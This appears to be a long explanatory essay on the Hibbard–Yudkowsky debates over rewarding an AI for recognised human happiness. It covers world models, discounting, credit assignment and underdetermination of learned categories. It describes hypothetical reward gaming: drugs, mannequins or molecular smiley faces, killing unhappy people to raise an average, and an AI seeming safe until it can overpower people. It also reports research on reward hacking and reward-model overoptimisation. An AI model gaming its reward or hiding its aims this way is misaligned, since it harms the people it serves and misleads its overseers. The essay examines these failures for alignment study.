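# How learned world models turn proxy reward signals into long-term human values

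## The claim that simple signals grow into broad values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, largely by trial and error, to increase a numerical reward that it receives as it acts. Designers who want such a program to serve human welfare must decide what to reward, and nobody can measure a good life directly. A smile or a cheerful voice is much easier to detect, so it can serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. In the early 2000s Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on data visualisation and machine intelligence, argued that this proxy would be enough for a truly intelligent AI. He argued that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness would learn what makes people happy over a lifetime and come to value those things as well. His critics thought the AI would find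 an easier way to get smiles.

The two sides debated each other most directly in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) opened the thread by criticising the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make advanced AI safer. On 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring any machine that learns and exceeds some threshold of computing power (he guessed 10¹⁵ operations a second) to have "human happiness" as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that algorithm would then supply the reward.

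Yudkowsky (2003) replied that an AI built to this rule could satisfy it with "euphoride", his name for a bliss drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical power to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that this describes a stimulus-response loop and has nothing to do with intelligence. He wrote that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of behaviour. An intelligent mind would therefore equate human happiness with a loving family life, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, a meaningful vocation and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, poor health and drug addiction. He called this growth of simple values into rich ones "elaboration", compared it to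 a baby's growing love for its mother, and said it "will happen in any truly intelligent AI". He also gave himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky's two examples raise different problems. In the drug example, people may really feel good, but few of us would call theirs a good life. In the mannequin example, nobody is happy at all, and the machine is wrong to count the mannequins' faces as happy. A reply that resolves the first problem may not resolve the second.

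### Reward, prediction and credit

Hibbard's answer leans on a handful of terms from reinforcement learning. Someone growing tomatoes for the first time can illustrate all of them.

A *reward signal* is the number a learning agent receives at each step and learns to increase over time. For the gardener it might be the weight of ripe fruit picked that day, which is zero for months. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, such as the whole season's crop. Researchers usually shrink the later terms of that sum by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, much as the gardener might prefer a tomato this week to one in September. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, then

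return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the aim of learning as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected discounted return. A reward a hundred steps away keeps 37% of its weight when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only about 0.003% when γ is 0.9.

A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. For example, an experienced gardener expects a good crop from a bed of healthy seedlings that has yielded nothing yet. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that an effective agent chooses its actions by this long-run estimate and not by immediate reward alone. When people say they value freedom, they usually mean something other than a forecast of reward, and Hibbard's argument switches between the two senses.

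A *world model* is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the situation and the agent's action. A gardener, for example, can predict that a week without water in July will ruin the plants without having to try it. According to Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, such a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions and events caused a later reward, such as whether the August crop came from the compost dug in during March or the watering can bought in July. Pignatelli (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the difficulty to noisy, delayed feedback that contains almost no information about causes. A world model helps because the agent can try out actions in it. According to the survey *World Models* (2026),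 an agent that has learned one can plan many steps ahead and assign credit for distant returns without further experience of the real environment.

Whether this answers the drug example depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug brings 10 units of visible happiness today and a loss of 1 unit every day afterwards, while the company of friends brings 1 unit a day. With γ at 0.5, the drug's return is 9 and the friends' is 2, so a short-sighted agent hands out the drug. With γ at 0.99, the drug's return is −89 and the friends' is 100, so the agent favours friends. Hibbard made the same argument without numbers in a message of 16 May 2003, saying that brain chemicals give only short-term happiness and that an intelligent AI will learn this.

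Suppose a drug has no comedown and brings 10 units every day forever. At γ = 0.99 its return is 1,000, ten times the return from friends, and that ratio is the same at any discount factor. Euphoride is presumably a drug of this kind. Hibbard's reply holds for the drugs people have now, but an AI capable enough to be a concern could probably design better ones.

### Hibbard's design and its safeguards

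The proposal was already two years old when Yudkowsky attacked it. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, started from the weakness of laws for robots. Laws are ambiguous, and he feared a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, in the sense of built-in values that guide learning. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. That machine would learn to predict future human happiness, roughly as investors' programs predict prices, and its predictions would count as values too. (Yudkowsky's complaint in 2003 was, in effect, that a reward has loopholes just as a law does.)

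Hibbard's message of 26 May 2003 explains why he began with a signal as crude as a smile. A goal such as "universal altruism" exists only in words, and words mean nothing to a machine until it has connected them with sensory experience. Until then, it needs some other reward to learn from. Machine learning could already, or would soon, recognise emotion in a face, so engineers could build a definition of happiness and inspectors could check it. Hibbard also wanted a precise definition because he expected rich and powerful organisations to exploit any vagueness in an AI's goals for their own benefit.

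Hibbard based the predictive part of the claim on his account of the mind. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2002) described consciousness as a simulator that solves the credit assignment problem, and he expected machines to weigh immediate gratification against long-term happiness much as people do for themselves. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued more explicitly that the reward should reflect long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. He proposed to secure this with a simulation model of the conditions that cause life satisfaction and discount rates that weight long-term life satisfaction heavily.

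Hibbard saw early that such a reward could go badly wrong. If the reward is average happiness, an AI can raise it by causing the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people's happiness is 8, 7 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the average is 5.3, and it rises to 7.5 if the unhappiest person dies. A better world model would not prevent this, since it would only predict the rise more reliably. In 2001 Hibbard proposed rejecting any single average and following the example of a mother's love, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

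The 2005 essay turned this into two rules. The AI should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people, a principle Hibbard drew from the philosopher John Rawls, and it should keep counting people after death, at the lowest possible happiness value. In the example, a death would then lower the average from 5.3 to 5. But once anybody has died, the least happy person counted is beyond help, so the first rule gives no guidance. Hibbard noticed a version of this problem for living people whom nothing can console. He wrote that it should be avoided, and hoped that a superintelligence would be able to console anyone.

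Further precautions were that the machines should have no basic values in their own interest, and should seek people's company only when people want it. They should acquire more computing power only if they predict a net gain in human happiness from doing so. Their teachers should be sane people of good will.

Most of these are corrections that a designer writes into the reward by hand, which suggests that elaboration alone may not produce human values. An AI that maximises average happiness would also elaborate its values, and it would come to value the deaths of miserable people because they raise the average.

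### What elaboration amounts to

Hibbard's message of 11 May 2003 contains the fullest statement of the idea. He proposed that the AI's initial values should be simple measures of human happiness. As the AI develops, these grow into a model of long-term human happiness and connect with many derived values about what makes people happy, in general and in particular cases. Three days later Durant Schoon, another member of the list, asked why this elaboration would happen at all, and what would make it happen in the right way and for the right reasons (Schoon 2003). Hibbard replied that elaboration is the creation of subgoals, and that "right reasons" is a value judgement, which can come only from the AI's base values.

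This makes the claim easier to believe and also weaker. An agent that seeks recognised happiness and predicts well will surely form subgoals. But it values a subgoal instrumentally, for what it leads to, rather than terminally, for itself. A commuter who values the car for getting to work will take the train when the train is faster. If friendship and freedom are subgoals on the way to recognised happiness, the AI has reason to protect them only until something else produces recognised happiness more efficiently.

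Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already had a similar argument in December 2002, about a different failure in which an AI able to rewrite itself deletes the machinery that adjusts its goals. Hibbard suggested that Yudkowsky was forgetting the simulation model. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he had assumed such a model all along, and wrote, "I confess that I don't see how this changes anything at all." He added that human moral feeling came from specific pressures in human evolution and that reinforcement alone would not reproduce it.

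Later mathematics supports Hibbard on one point. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, with a bounded rate of failure, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They showed how to extract the model from the agent's choices alone. No procedure can extract a useful model from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. So a capable, far-sighted AI will have something like Hibbard's simulation model, though a simple stimulus-response loop need not. In the 2025 proof, however, the agent is given its goals, and the same world model serves whichever goal it is given, so the model does not determine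 what the agent wants.

Hibbard would not have disputed this. "Values and intelligence are independent," he wrote on 26 May 2003, the same month he called elaboration inevitable. He held that the designer supplies the reward for human happiness and intelligence fills in the rest. He also conceded that there could be no absolute guarantee against drift once AIs began to design their successors. He put his hope in keeping humans "in the loop", so that their reactions would keep supplying the reward.

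### The premises, one by one

The prediction that an AI will come to value health, family and freedom thus rests on claims about separate parts of the system:

1. The recogniser, the component that turns faces, voices and gestures into reward, tracks happiness.
2. The world model is accurate about what makes people happy.
3. Credit for that happiness reaches causes that lie far in the past.
4. What gains credit as a cause of happiness is what people value.
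5. The agent goes on caring about the people, and does not come to care about the signal in their place.

Each of these can hold or fail separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

In the mannequin example, the recogniser wrongly classifies mannequins as people. Even with flawless predictions and a long horizon, the AI still fills the world with mannequins because they trigger the reward. Hibbard replied in 2005 that the objection assumes humans can recognise people and their expressions better than a superintelligent machine will, which he called absurd, and that the machine must constantly relearn its classifications. Hibbard (2006) still defended this position after the example had changed to molecular smiley faces.

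Recognising happiness accurately does not help an AI that is wrong about what causes it. The AI might notice that people smile on the day they move to a bigger house, but never connect the move with the friends they stop seeing. Hibbard thought people make this kind of mistake about themselves, and he explained pleasure-seekers' failure to find happiness partly by their inaccurate models of what causes it. General competence may not fix this either, because a rare but terrible side effect is an improbable transition, and Richens and colleagues found that an agent can meet their standard of competence without having learned the improbable transitions in its environment.

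An agent can also predict later consequences accurately but give them little weight. In the drug example, the agent with γ = 0.5 can predict the comedown perfectly, but it still hands out the drug because it heavily discounts the bad days that follow.

The case of the drug without a comedown is harder to dismiss. The recogniser correctly identifies people as happy, the forecast is correct and the horizon is long enough, but nothing ensures that people want this outcome. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2002, when he asked what happens if someone has goals beyond happiness, or if happiness turns out not to be what people really wanted. For example, a patient may prefer a grim diagnosis to a comfortable lie. Hibbard's move from pleasure to life satisfaction reduces the problem, because people can be dissatisfied with a life that feels pleasant. But the problem remains if the AI can also change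 what satisfies them.

An AI could understand human happiness completely and still prefer to feed its recogniser recordings of laughter. Hibbard's wording in May 2003 raises this worry. He told Schoon that happiness is the signal of positive values in humans, and that "observation of that signal is the positive value for the AI". Taken literally, this means the AI values an observation, and observations can be faked. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) later addressed arguments that agents with rewards defined on their observations will choose to delude themselves, and proposed computing the agent's goal from its learned model of the world instead. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) also discussed corruption of the reward generator, and argued that an agent can avoid it by judging what happens at one moment as people living at another moment would see it.

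## Turning faces and voices into a reward, and what the examples leave open

The recogniser supplies the only reward in Hibbard's design, so its mistakes affect everything the AI learns afterwards. Researchers have since built recognisers that work on small tasks. In June 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about whether anyone could safely let a recogniser control a superintelligent machine. They disagreed mostly about how much a set of labelled examples can teach.

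### From a face to a number

Engineers usually build a recogniser by *supervised learning*, in which a program adjusts itself until its answers match labels that people have attached to a set of examples. For faces, the process goes roughly like this:

1. People collect recordings of faces and label each one, for instance "happy" or "unhappy".
2. Software finds the face in each video frame and measures it, for example by estimating how far the corners of the mouth have risen.
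3. A neural network learns to predict the label from the measurements.
4. Given a new face, the network outputs a score, such as a 0.9 probability that the person is happy.
5. The learning agent receives that score as its reward.

The agent receives only the score, not the person's feelings. A delighted guest and a polite one may both produce 0.9, and what that score means depends on what the labels recorded.

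In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the viewers in proportion to the taxi's score, to give them a reason to care, and never asked them to teach it anything. They then trained a network to predict which of the three events had just happened from a few moments of facial and head movement. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could later try it on a different task.

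Reading these faces is hard even for people. Six of the researchers watched the recordings next to a version of the game with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the objects by value. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.21, and only one clearly beat chance. The network also beat chance on episodes it had not been trained on. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi adjusted its driving to each person's face. It outscored a randomly driving taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring a ranking of the objects that leads to the best possible driving.

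The researchers next used a robot arm that sorts rubbish, which earned 2 points for recycling a can and lost 1 for recycling anything else. Fourteen of the original viewers watched recorded runs. The network trained on the taxi task ranked eight runs from the viewers' faces and scored 0.70 on the same scale. The robot learned nothing, because the network only ranked runs that the researchers had planned in advance. But the result suggests that a recogniser can learn something about approval that carries over to a task it wasn't trained on.

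This supports Hibbard's proposal, with limits. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They trained the network to predict the taxi's points, which were known exactly, so they didn't have to decide what each smile meant. Nobody has a score like that for a human life. The taxi's actions also had no large long-term consequences, so a viewer's face a second later was a fair guide to how well things had gone. But a patient may look distressed on hearing a diagnosis that the doctor was right to give.

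### Brain signals and simulated feelings

People can fake a smile, so some researchers have tried to read approval from the brain. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp. The brain produces a characteristic response when a person sees something go wrong. A classifier trained on recordings from 12 people estimated the probability of that response, and the researchers computed

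reward from the brain signal = 1 − probability that the person saw an error.

A probability of 0.2 therefore gives a reward of 0.8. The researchers combined this with ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and trained a simulated robot arm to move a can to a goal past obstacles such as a lemon and a cereal box. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. In the same period, it never succeeded without the brain signal, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed, hand-designed reward. Results varied widely from run to run.

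But the recordings came from an earlier experiment with a different robot, and Kim and colleagues replayed them during training. None of the 12 people ever saw this arm. The simulation presumably determined which moments counted as errors, and the recordings added realistic noise. So the experiment shows that an agent can learn from a noisy brain signal, but it cannot show that the signal contains preferences the designers did not already know about.

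In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University used a slower signal, blood flow in the front of the brain, which a headband measures with infrared light. They recorded 25 people watching or controlling a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird, and used classifiers to predict from the signal how well the agent was doing. The classifiers averaged 67% when distinguishing good from bad behaviour and 46% when choosing among three grades, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

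The following year, the group used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up a cube (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*). Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference, but the robot learned faster when the signal instead adjusted its estimates of each action's long-run value. Santaniello and colleagues also point out that the people in the headbands may have judged the robot differently from the labels, in which "good" meant close to what a near-optimal program would have done. As with the taxi, the recogniser learned the experimenters' standard from the viewers' signals.

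Some newer systems compute the reward without observing a person. *EmoReward* (2026) describes a reward for training a program that generates videos of emotional faces. A detector rates eight facial movements from 0 to 1, including the raised cheeks and lip corners of a smile, and the reward for each is the smaller of the requested and detected values divided by the larger. If the script calls for lip corners raised to 0.8 and the generated face shows 0.6, that part of the score is 0.75. The program earns its reward by generating the faces that the detector rates. This is fine for making videos, which need convincing faces but don't need anyone to be happy. In Hibbard's design, the same arrangement would reward the system for making Yudkowsky's mannequins, even if no one were happy.

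Chatbot training also turns emotional reactions into rewards, using words instead of faces. *RLVER* (2025) rewards a model for the final mood of a simulated user, on a scale from 0 to 100. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has a simulated user react to several possible replies to the same message, scores each reaction as +1, 0 or −1, and rewards the replies that do better than the alternatives. Simulated users cost little and don't tire, but the reward now depends on one model's guess about how a person would feel. An agent trained on it learns to write replies that the model predicts will make a person feel good, even if the prediction is wrong.

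### Yudkowsky's two datasets

The 2006 argument began when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether such an AI would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard replied on 5 June, much as he had about the mannequins, that a superintelligent machine would recognise people better than humans do, so a smiley face would not fool it.

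In a message to Hibbard a week later, Yudkowsky made his case with two lists of images. The AI trains on the first list, in which people have labelled every image. It sees the second, unlabelled list after it has become superintelligent. That list includes images of nanofactories, imagined machines that build things atom by atom. The table shows how two rules would sort both lists.

| Images | Label | Rule: "a smiling person" | Rule: "anything with a smile shape" |
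|---|---|---|---|
| First list: 3 smiles | good | good | good |
| First list: 6 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 1 car | bad | bad | bad |
| Second list: 2 smiles | none | good | good |
| Second list: 3 smiley faces | none | bad | good |
| Second list: dogs, cats, boats, galaxies, nanofactories | none | bad | bad |

Both rules get every training image right, and they disagree only about the smiley faces. The labels give the AI no reason to prefer one rule to the other. This is underdetermination, the condition in which the same evidence fits several categories equally well. (The first list even fits the rule "any human face", because nobody in it is frowning. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replaced the dogs with frowns, which rules that out but leaves the smiley faces.)

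Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. Any computer can do that, he wrote, by checking whether the two images have identical pixels. But nothing in a picture of a smiley face marks it as a bad example of happiness. To sort the images into "good" and "bad", the AI needs to know what the person who wants them sorted has in mind, and it can learn that only from the labels.

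*Magical Categories* counts the possible ways to categorize images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A category divides those images into members and non-members, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, there are only 16 possible images and 2^16, or 65,536, possible categories. If somebody labels 10 of the 16 images, each of the other six could still be a member or a non-member, so 2^6, or 64, categories fit every label. To choose among those 64, a learner needs an *inductive bias*, which is a built-in preference, such as one for simple rules.

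Adding smiley faces to the training set and labeling them bad works for smiley faces, but the designer has to think of each kind of fake in advance. Yudkowsky's next example was a realistic sculpture of a tiny human face. Correcting the AI as it goes along has a timing problem. As Yudkowsky had told Hibbard on 6 June, a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody can mark that as a mistake. Once it can, the frowns of a few horrified people count for little against an enormous number of tiny smiles.

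Yudkowsky also argued that some category boundaries do not exist until people decide where to put them. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Labelled photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help an AI settle her case, because nobody there had to think about life support and the labels would only answer an easier question. Yudkowsky thinks "happy person" is another such category, whose boundaries depend on a great many human values. He used "magical categories" for simple words that designers expect to convey all of those values to a machine.

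### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story he admitted he had never traced to its source. The US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of forest with tanks and 100 without, train the network on half of them, and find that it classifies the other half correctly. The Pentagon tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

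Testing on the second half of the photographs did not expose the problem because they had the same flaw as the first half. In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky also described the reverse case, in which somebody wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels, and found to their dismay that the machine had learned to detect tanks. Whether the network failed depends on what its makers wanted, which the photographs do not show.

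The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree about the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None leads to an original report. The most likely source is an incident that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described to Yudkowsky in 2013. Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone found out whether he was right. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did work on recognising tanks from the air at about that time, but their method filtered out overall brightness, and the Army liked the results enough to classify them.

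Milder versions of the problem do occur. In one comparison that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports, a program trained to find cars in one collection of photographs scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. Another image classifier, of an older type, recognised horses partly by the photographer's copyright mark. Unlike the program in the story, these got worse on new pictures without becoming useless. The essay argues that shortcuts have also become harder to learn, because modern networks train on millions of pictures from many cameras and places, and few shortcuts work across all of them.

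### Hibbard's answers

Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a proposal he had never made, to use the Army's kind of neural network. He saw reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and said that any number of algorithms could fill it, including many that nobody had invented. Yudkowsky answered that one can always appeal to an unspecified algorithm that lacks the problem, and that Hibbard had not produced one. That seems fair to me, but Yudkowsky had not shown that every algorithm has the problem.

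In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) then accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, because an AI that fills the galaxy with smiley faces would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn that difference, and that Yudkowsky must have known it.

There is no contradiction if the recogniser is separate from the rest of the AI, as in the 2001 design. The AI could correctly distinguish a smiley face from a person and still receive reward for the smiley face, because the simpler, hard-wired recogniser produces the reward. By 2006 Hibbard had dropped hard-wiring and wanted the AI to keep relearning its categories from human agreement, so the charge of contradiction is more reasonable against his later design.

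Hibbard gave his best answer on 15 June. He wrote that people constantly rely on classifying things as other people do, and that they agree well enough to understand each other. He argued that an AI will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them during learning. He allowed that some cases are ambiguous and that no AI will match every human, but said the consensus on what counts as a human is close to unanimous and plainly excludes tiny molecular smiley faces. He also accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion to replace "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do".

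Children, like machines, face an astronomical number of categories that fit the few smiles they have seen, yet nearly all children settle on the same one. So people must share an inductive bias, and a machine might acquire something close to it by studying enough human judgements. Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows that the labels alone do not determine which category a learner picks, but it leaves open whether a machine would pick a different one from a person.

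But a consensus can guide the AI only where people have formed one. Hibbard expected people to take on other physical forms, and perhaps to become superintelligent machines. Few people today have a considered view on whether a copy of someone's mind running on a computer is that person, or whether its reports of happiness should count. An AI that could make billions of such copies would need an answer. Hibbard did not claim certainty here, and wrote that "more likely" is about the best we can expect.

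Hibbard proposed to train a recogniser of human happiness early and make its output the AI's goal. His later defenders add that many critics miss this when they object that an AI may understand human happiness and not care about it, because he never claimed that understanding would make it care. His proposal depends on whether the recogniser can learn the right category from examples, and his defenders think Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about this. *Magical Categories* mocks the idea of training a neural network to play chess on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2017 the company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the results of games against itself, with the help of a search through possible moves.

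Chess is an easier case, though, because the rules determine who won. Every label is correct, and AlphaZero could get a correct label for any strange new position by playing it out. An odd way of winning was still a win, but no rule automatically checks whether an odd way of producing happy faces should count as a success.

### Ordinary images and images chosen for their score

Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about everyday pictures. Image classifiers matched human accuracy on a standard test of everyday objects years ago. Given a photograph of a smiling woman and a yellow smiley badge, a current AI model will identify which is a person. It may well pick both if asked which is smiling, as most people would. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Mona Lisa, who is obviously smiling if the task is to sort paintings. The model has one category for smiling people and another for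 smiling faces in general, and the designer still has to get the intended one into the reward.

An AI trained to increase its reward searches for whatever the recogniser scores highest, which is a harsher test than everyday pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser is right about 99,999 in every 100,000 possible situations, and that the remaining one is a fake that scores higher than any real happiness. An agent that considers ten situations chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a fake. An agent that considers a million will find about ten fakes and almost always choose one of them, even though the recogniser is just as accurate as before.

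Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune demonstrated this with images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They started from random pictures and repeatedly kept and altered the ones a classifier scored highest. The resulting patterns look like static or wallpaper to people, but the classifier labelled them as familiar objects, such as a cheetah, with more than 99% confidence. The same classifier did well on ordinary photographs.

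Something similar happens with the learned rewards that developers use to train language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a large reward model play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept climbing, while the score from the large model rose for a time and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the imitation liked best, the true score followed a simple curve:

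true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at 2 when d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Larger imitations, trained on more data, held up better under the same amount of selection.

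These results are some years old, and recognisers have improved a great deal since, but the problem has persisted so far. In 2025, *RLVER* still described reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as a pervasive challenge for learned rewards in large-scale training. It proposes scores from a simulated user as a remedy, because researchers can inspect how the user's mood changes from turn to turn. This helps them notice reward hacking after the model has started doing it.

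A recogniser can agree with people about nearly every face they will ever see and still be unsafe to maximise. Hibbard's confidence came from that agreement, but his proposal requires the recogniser to stay accurate even when its output is being maximised by the most capable optimiser anyone has built. Continued human feedback could catch some of the fakes, if people see them in time and recognise them as fakes.

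One of Yudkowsky's worries would remain even if a recogniser identified smiles without error. He imagined an AI that has learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. Once it has the power, it takes a person's face, wires it into a permanent smile and makes copies. The AI has learned the category correctly, but the designer chose the wrong category to reward. Hibbard's later target, long-term life satisfaction, is a better choice but much harder to label from a face.

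### Whether the right category is the natural one

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has given the best reason to think that a machine would pick the category people mean. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the structure of the world makes some categories more useful than others. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture what matters about them to anything across the room. Any mind that needs to predict the air's effects at a distance has reason to learn those numbers, whether it is a human brain or a neural network. Wentworth expects the same to hold for everyday concepts such as trees and people.

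If he is right, a well-trained AI only has to choose among the concepts it already uses to predict the world, not among 2^(2^65,536) categories. If about a thousand of those concepts are plausible, ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels could single one out, since 2^10 is 1,024. That would explain why modern models, like children, can learn what someone means from a handful of examples.

In *Alignment by Default* (2020), Wentworth applied this to human values. An AI first learns about the world from a large amount of unlabelled data, and may form a concept of what people value because that concept helps predict what they do. Designers then train the AI on an imperfect proxy for human values. If its concept of human values matches the proxy more closely than its other concepts do, the AI could adopt that concept as its goal despite the proxy's flaws. Hibbard hoped for a similar result from smiles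 but never supplied a mechanism.

The wrong category may be natural too. A smile shape is a simple and useful concept, and so is "whatever the person labelling these pictures will approve of". If the labellers make systematic mistakes, the concept of what they approve of will fit the labels better than the concept of what is good for them, and more data of the same kind will widen the gap. Wentworth recognised this danger. Adding frowns to Yudkowsky's first list rules out one wrong category, but no list of labels can rule out the concept of what the labellers will approve of.

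Another difficulty is that a concept of human happiness learned from ordinary lives may summarise those lives well but give little guidance about the unusual ones that a powerful optimiser could create. Temperature, similarly, is a good summary of the air in a room because the molecules are moving in an ordinary way. Yudkowsky's point about Terri Schiavo applies here, because where people themselves have to argue about a case, there may be no natural boundary for the AI to find.

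Wentworth's argument also depends on the AI gaining a broad understanding of the world before the labels arrive, so that the labels can point to a concept it already has. Hibbard's 2001 plan reverses this order. Simple machines first learn to read faces, when they have few concepts besides the shapes of mouths and eyes, and engineers then freeze the result before the more intelligent machine starts to learn.

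## How a world model carries reward back to distant causes

Even a perfect recogniser only scores smiles as they happen. Hibbard expected an agent to value health, but to do so it must also work out that some of today's smiles come from something a person did months or years ago. A small invented example shows how it could do this and what the method leads to.

Imagine an agent that looks after one person and receives a smile score between 0 and 1 each week as its reward. In the first week it can offer a snack or a walk. The snack brings a score of 1.0 that week and 0.5 every week afterwards. The walk brings only 0.2 that week, because the person would rather stay in, but 0.6 every week afterwards, because the person is healthier. (One walk does not have permanent effects, but pretending that it does keeps the sums short.)

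Compared with the snack, the walk loses 0.8 now and gains 0.1 in every later week. The later weeks have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). The walk therefore has the higher return when

0.1 · γ/(1 − γ) > 0.8, that is, when γ > 8/9.

At γ = 0.95 the later weeks have a total weight of 19, so the returns are

snack: 1.0 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5

walk: 0.2 + 0.6 × 19 = 11.6

This agent prefers the walk because health leads to smiles, so health has acquired value even though nobody told the agent that health is good. This is a very small working example of Hibbard's elaboration.

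It does require a weekly discount factor very close to 1, though. At γ = 0.95, a reward loses half its weight about every 14 weeks, so a smile ten years away counts for almost nothing. For that smile to keep half its weight, γ has to be about 0.9987.

### Learning as the weeks go by

The calculation above assumes that the agent already knows what snacks and walks lead to. A real agent has to find out. The best-known method is *temporal-difference learning*, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes as the one idea most central and novel to reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each situation s, and corrects it after every step:

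V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the next situation, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the return, which the agent makes one step later, when it knows slightly more. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. Neuroscientists have found a similar quantity in the activity of dopamine cells. The agent needs no model of the world and does not have to wait for the final outcome, because it learns from its own later estimates.

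The person is "fit" after the walk and "unfit" after the snack. The true values of these states are 0.6/(1 − 0.95) = 12 for "fit" and 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 for "unfit". Suppose the agent starts with both estimates at 0, uses α = 0.1, and watches one fit person and one unfit person. Its estimate for "fit" is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 after one week and about 0.12 after two. Each week closes only 0.5% of the remaining gap between an estimate and its true value. The agent's estimates therefore favour the snack for the first 109 weeks, more than two years, although the walk was the better choice throughout.

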